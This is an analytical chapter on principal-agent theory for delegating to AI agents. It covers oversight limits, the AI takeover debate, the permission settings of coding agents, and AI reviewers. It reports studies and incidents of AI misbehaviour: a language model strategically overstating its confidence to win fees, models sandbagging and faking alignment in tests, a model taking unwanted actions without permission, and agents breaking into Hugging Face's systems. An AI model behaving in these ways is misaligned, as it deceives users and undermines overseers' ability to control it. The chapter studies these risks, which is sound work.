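A person may accept lower pay in exchange for control, but an AI agent has no salary to give up. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded principal takes on more people than she can profitably supervise because her other subordinates then work harder. If her AI agents always work equally hard, she has no such incentive and should stop adding them sooner. She also does not need a reputation for restraint, since overruling an AI agent does not reduce its later effort. Search still costs money, but the principal now chooses how much to do and pays for the computing time herself.

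Other reasons to delegate still apply. An AI agent may have information that would take too long to explain, it may act faster than the principal can read, and it saves her attention. These are reasons to let it act without asking first, while she keeps the right to stop it.

The value of that right depends on what she can undo. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, include reversibility among the task features that should determine how much freedom an AI agent gets. An agent can draft an email or flag a database entry with little risk, but nobody can recall an email sent to a customer. They also ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes, a number management researchers call the span of control. The answer depends on the task and on how much reliability matters compared with cost.

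Suppose one person supervises ten AI agents that each take 20 actions an hour, and she can check 30 actions an hour, or 15 per cent of the total. If one action in ten is hard to reverse, she can require prior approval for those 20 and still check ten of the others afterwards. With more than 15 agents, she could no longer check even all the actions that are hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues say that for critical tasks, monitoring may cost so much that a human is the cheaper choice.

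### Does the theory apply to AI at all?

Some writers have used principal-agent theory, which includes models of delegation, to judge how dangerous advanced AI might be. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual failure in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profit, at the expense of what people want. Systems that seek influence would spread, and people would eventually lose control.

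The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency problems to support predictions of this kind of disaster. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra gains they get because others cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson expects these rents, and the principal's losses, to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. A principal who loses 10 on work worth 100 might lose 100 on work worth 1,000, and would still be much better off. He argues that the literature has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal, and that its models usually assume perfectly rational agents already. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable ones.

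Stuart Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, and the comments below it discuss the monarch. Advisers sometimes depose young rulers, an agency problem that economists seldom if ever list. One commenter pointed out that these depositions are evidence about the gap in ability only if child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult ones. Armstrong also argues that people cannot count on their institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, whereas most agency models assume that courts enforce contracts.

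Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, conclude that the literature does not refute Christiano's scenario and is not very informative about it. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually high rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents from their tasks and later use the accumulated wealth and influence against human interests. Agency models can estimate the rents, but they do not cover what an agent does with them. Competition might keep the rents low, since AI systems are easy to copy.

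Even less of the theory deals with accidents, in which an AI takes a harmful action that its principal never thought of. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose she expects an AI agent's projects to bring her 0.8 of her best payoff, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it does something unforeseen, with a loss to her of 100 times her best payoff. Her true expected payoff is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 100 ≈ −0.21. She delegates because she leaves out the second term, and she cannot learn from any model of delegation that she should include it. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that a model of such accidents is easy to write, and that its conclusion may be too obvious to have interested economists.

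She might also knowingly take the risk. If nine tenths of the loss fell on other people, delegating would be worth 0.792 − 0.1 = 0.69 to her. Carlier and Davidson mention this possibility for principals under strong competitive pressure and consider it a matter for public economics, which studies harm to third parties.

Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two. This weakens Hanson's argument considerably, because a literature that has hardly examined the gap cannot show that it is harmless. But it doesn't support the claim that the gap is harmful either. They are similarly sceptical about models that limit an agent to a permitted set of actions, because these models assume that the agent will stay within the limits. That is reasonable for a division manager whose payments go through the finance department, but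 whether a highly capable AI would stay within its limits may be the main question.

### Rewards, monitoring and penalties

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) finds that the usual remedies for agency problems fit AI agents poorly. A share of the profits motivates a manager because he wants money, but an AI agent pursues whatever its developers built it to pursue. They could build one that cares about its own wealth, but this would create the conflict of interest that incentive pay is supposed to reduce. Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence, which a bonus would not fix, for example when a customer-service system misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case.

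Monitoring is difficult because AI agents work quickly, on a large scale and sometimes in unexpected ways. People also buy them to outperform humans, so a human may not be able to judge their work reliably. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways. Fines and prison sentences don't deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom, and shutting it down may disrupt any important operations that depend on it.

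Kolt's argument about incentives is convincing for pay but less so for training, which rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. Training can therefore give a model aims that conflict with its user's, even if nobody intended this. *Governing AI Agents* itself cites evidence that AI systems deceive and manipulate users. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues that hidden information and misaligned goals make agency theory the best framework for studying AI agents, including those that work for other AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no hidden agenda, but note that models in controlled tests have deliberately underperformed and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

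### When an agent exaggerates its confidence

If pay and penalties do not work, a principal might rely on an AI agent's record, delegating more to it after successes and less after failures. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study how this affects an agent that earns a fee whenever someone delegates to it. The agent states how confident it is before each task, and the user decides whether to delegate or do the task herself.

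Suppose a software engineer can write a feature herself at a cost of 4, or pay an AI agent a fee of 1 to write it. A working feature is worth 10 to her, and her own always work. She gets 6 by writing it herself and 10p − 1 by delegating, where p is the agent's chance of success, so she should delegate if p is above 0.7. Half the features are easy for the agent and half are hard. It succeeds at 90 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. The agent can distinguish the two kinds, and it reports either high or low confidence for the feature it has been given.

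An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees. If a strategic agent always reports high confidence, the engineer should act on such a report only when she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the agent is honest. In the full model she is also unsure of the agent's ability, but the example leaves this out.

Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent never reports truthfully in equilibrium when its report affects its payoff. If the engineer expected truthful reports, she would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck, since one easy feature in ten fails. The agent could then exaggerate without penalty. In Sobel's model, by contrast, an adviser who lied was exposed at once.

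Suppose she thinks the agent is 50 per cent likely to be honest, and there are two tasks. If strategic agents always report high confidence, one failure after such a report lowers her estimate to 12.5 per cent, and she stops delegating. After a success it is still 41 per cent, which is enough. A strategic agent with a hard feature therefore weighs a fee now against a 60 per cent chance of losing the next one. If it puts a weight of δ on the current fee and 1 − δ on the later one, it always exaggerates when

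(44) δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − q

where q is its chance of success at a hard task. With q = 0.4, this means any δ above 0.375. A more patient agent exaggerates only some of the time.

Now suppose she starts out 80 per cent sure the agent is honest. One failure lowers her estimate to 36 per cent, which is still above one third, so she goes on delegating. The agent can then exaggerate no matter how much it values the future, so a strong reputation makes it less careful.

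The agent can also protect its record by admitting low confidence, because the user then does the task herself and never finds out whether the agent would have failed. Arghal and colleagues find that the agent may even understate its confidence in easy tasks, but only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority.

### What a language model did in the same position

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the present, the model reported high confidence on 98 per cent of the tasks it would probably complete and 56 per cent of those it would probably fail. In cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always exaggerate, the model did so about 72 per cent of the time, mainly because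 it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

They also tested it on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances:

| Result | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Extra confidence in correct answers compared with wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90 per cent or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

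The last two rows matter most to a user. She could correct for an agent that always overstated its confidence by the same amount, but here the reports also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the reporting they measured in the first test, a user who believed every report would lose 68 per cent of what she could gain from delegating. She could recover about 20 of those 68 percentage points by learning how the agent reports. She could not recover the other 48, however sceptical she was, because the reports no longer contain the necessary information.

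These tests simulated the user with a formula for updating beliefs correctly, and real people may be easier or harder to deceive. The tests also gave the model an incentive to win fees. They show that a language model can respond to such an incentive without any training in the game, but they don't show how often commercial systems have that incentive. Users would have more reason to worry about a supplier that charges for each completed task, or trains its model to keep people using it, than about one that charges a flat fee.

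### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

A principal can avoid relying on what the AI reports about itself. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule that changes an AI's influence according to evidence from outside it. The organisation keeps an independently validated way of making the decision, and combines the two recommendations:

(45) action taken = ω × AI's recommendation + (1 − ω) × reference recommendation

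The weight ω ranges from 0, where the AI is ignored, to 1, where it is followed completely. If the AI recommends putting 60 per cent of a fund into shares and the established method recommends 40 per cent, an ω of 0.25 means the fund puts in 45 per cent. The weight depends on current conditions, the AI's past reliability and the possible damage from an error. The AI's stated confidence is also recorded, but the rule is designed so that a change in confidence alone has little effect.

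Dixon compared the adaptive rule with five simpler ones in simulations. When the AI was persistently poor, a method that quickly fell back on the reference recommendation did best. The adaptive rule did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. But Dixon scored all six by the objective the adaptive rule was designed for, which gives it an advantage. A firm with other priorities might rank them differently.

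Combining recommendations also works only when the decision is a matter of degree, such as how much to invest in shares. For an all-or-nothing decision, such as an acquisition, the firm would have to vary which cases the AI decides. The firm also needs to learn how reliable the AI is even when it trusts the AI little. This is easy with market forecasts, since prices show who was right whatever the firm did. But if the AI never writes the software, there is no result to examine, so an agent that has lost the principal's trust may be unable to regain it unless she gives it test work.

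### What does a record belong to?

AI developers regularly change their models, and an update can make part of a model's good track record irrelevant. A manager who did well last year, by contrast, is the same person this year. Arghal and colleagues likewise assume that the agent's honesty and ability stay fixed.

Suppose a firm thinks an AI agent is equally likely to be reliable, with a success rate of 99 per cent, or unreliable, with a rate of 90 per cent. Each success multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by 1.1, so the firm needs 31 successes in a row to become 95 per cent sure that it is. A single failure cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were, and the firm needs 25 more successes to make up for it. If the developer then releases an update, and the firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it changes the model so much that the old record is no longer relevant, the firm's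 confidence falls from 95 to 86 per cent. It needs 12 more successes to get back to 95 per cent. If new updates keep arriving before the firm has seen enough successes to make up for the last one, its confidence will not return to that level.

Copies have the opposite effect. Thirty-one copies of one model can complete 31 tasks in an afternoon, which shows as much about the model as one copy doing a task a day for a month. But a serious failure by one copy counts against all of them, so a firm may have to withdraw authority from every copy at once, whereas with 31 employees it could dismiss only the one who made the mistake.

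Like the executive with a fixed retirement date, a model that its developer will soon replace has little reason to behave well for the sake of future delegation. The developer stays in business, however, and Kolt cites an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that AI producers may care a great deal about their reputations and might train their agents to take those reputations into account. The relational contract would then be between the user and the developer. It should work best when users can trace a failure to a particular model and switch suppliers easily. Carlier and Davidson think that self-enforcing agreements with the AI itself would be of little use if it were too powerful for human institutions to constrain, because such an AI would gain little from further cooperation.

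A record also depends on what the agent was allowed to do while earning it. An agent that has written code safely for a year, with a person approving every change, has not shown that it would be safe without approval. A principal therefore needs to know what authority the agent really had to judge how far its record applies.

### Authority granted and authority exercised

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, studied three programs in which an AI writes and runs code: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. For each setting of each program, they worked out which outcomes were possible and the smallest group of participants, human or AI, that could bring each one about.

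| Program and setting | Possible outcomes | Outcomes that need a second participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 279 | User |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 279 | AI reviewer |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | None |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | None |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 473 | User |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 382 | User |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 7 | User |

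The names of the settings don't reliably show how much authority they give. Codex's Full Access adds only two possible outcomes. It mainly lets the AI bring about alone the 279 outcomes that otherwise need someone's approval. OpenCode's Plan setting is meant for planning and restricts how the AI edits files, but it allows the same outcomes as Build. Gemini's Plan setting, which is not in the table, reduces the possible outcomes to 76.

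Adding AI agents does not necessarily add checks. When Codex's main assistant starts further assistants, each has as much authority as the first and can act without the others' consent. Chen and colleagues call this replication, and distinguish it from separation, in which several participants must act together to produce an outcome. Kolt notes that in common law an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or if she cannot be reached in an emergency.

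When enabled, Gemini's optional AI reviewer separates authority, because nearly every outcome needs its agreement as well as the assistant's. How much safety this adds depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the assistant. If the assistant proposes something harmful once in 100 actions and the reviewer misses one harmful proposal in ten, one action in 1,000 does harm. If they make so many of the same mistakes that the reviewer misses half, one action in 200 does harm.

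*AuthorityLens* measures what each setting permits, which is closer to formal than to real authority. It doesn't measure how often the AI uses its permissions or whether the user reads the requests she approves. If she approves everything unread, the AI has as much control over the result under Ask for approval as under Full Access. An AI with Full Access has little real authority if she dictates every step. The measure also gives each of the 599 outcomes equal weight, although some could do far more damage than others.

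Records of approvals and interruptions would measure real authority more closely, but they have the same weakness as counts of overruled proposals. A user who approves 99 per cent of requests may have a very good agent or may have stopped reading them. Planted errors, like those Yin and colleagues propose as a way to pay reviewers, could show which is the case.

Long chains of delegation add to the problem. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them, which resembles Simon's area of acceptance. Current AI systems generally comply with any request that their safety training and instructions do not rule out. If one agent slightly misunderstands a request and passes it down the chain, the later agents might carry it out without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise an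 ambiguous request and ask a person about it, even if no rule forbids it, though each question takes up some of the attention that delegation was supposed to save.

### Taking authority back

A principal who has granted an AI agent too much authority can withdraw it, as OpenAI did in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Its persistence also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access.

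OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It also let users see and control more of what the model was doing, and then restored limited access. The company reports that improving the model's results on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in use. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which has an interest in showing that the repairs worked.

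OpenAI gave up a useful tool when it suspended the model. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the company had used it for mathematical work that, according to OpenAI, led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Only OpenAI's own staff were using the model, so the company could suspend it without breaking a contract or cutting off customers.

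An example with invented figures shows when a suspension like this is worthwhile. Suppose a model earns its developer 10 a week, but each week there is a 5 per cent chance of an accident that costs 300. The expected loss is 15 a week, so the developer should stop using the model. If safeguards with a one-off cost of 28 reduce the risk to 1 per cent, the model earns a net 7 a week, which covers their cost in four weeks. But if two thirds of the damage would fall on others, the developer's own expected loss without safeguards is only 5 a week, so it gains by continuing to use the model. A developer can therefore have good reason to suspend a model when it does, yet still do so later than would be best for everyone.

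A developer may need to withdraw authority from an AI model before releasing it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. One was that the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. In the formal models of delegation, the principal chooses an agent and then decides how much authority to give it. But an AI agent that can act on the outside world during training or testing already has some authority while its developer is still learning how it behaves.

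Withdrawal usually becomes more expensive the longer an organisation relies on an AI agent. Staff who used to do the work leave or lose practice, and other systems come to depend on the agent's output. Contingent delegation implies that the principal will then tolerate worse decisions before she steps in. Dixon's rule allows her to set the AI's weight to zero at any time, but this helps only if she has maintained the reference method while the AI was doing well.
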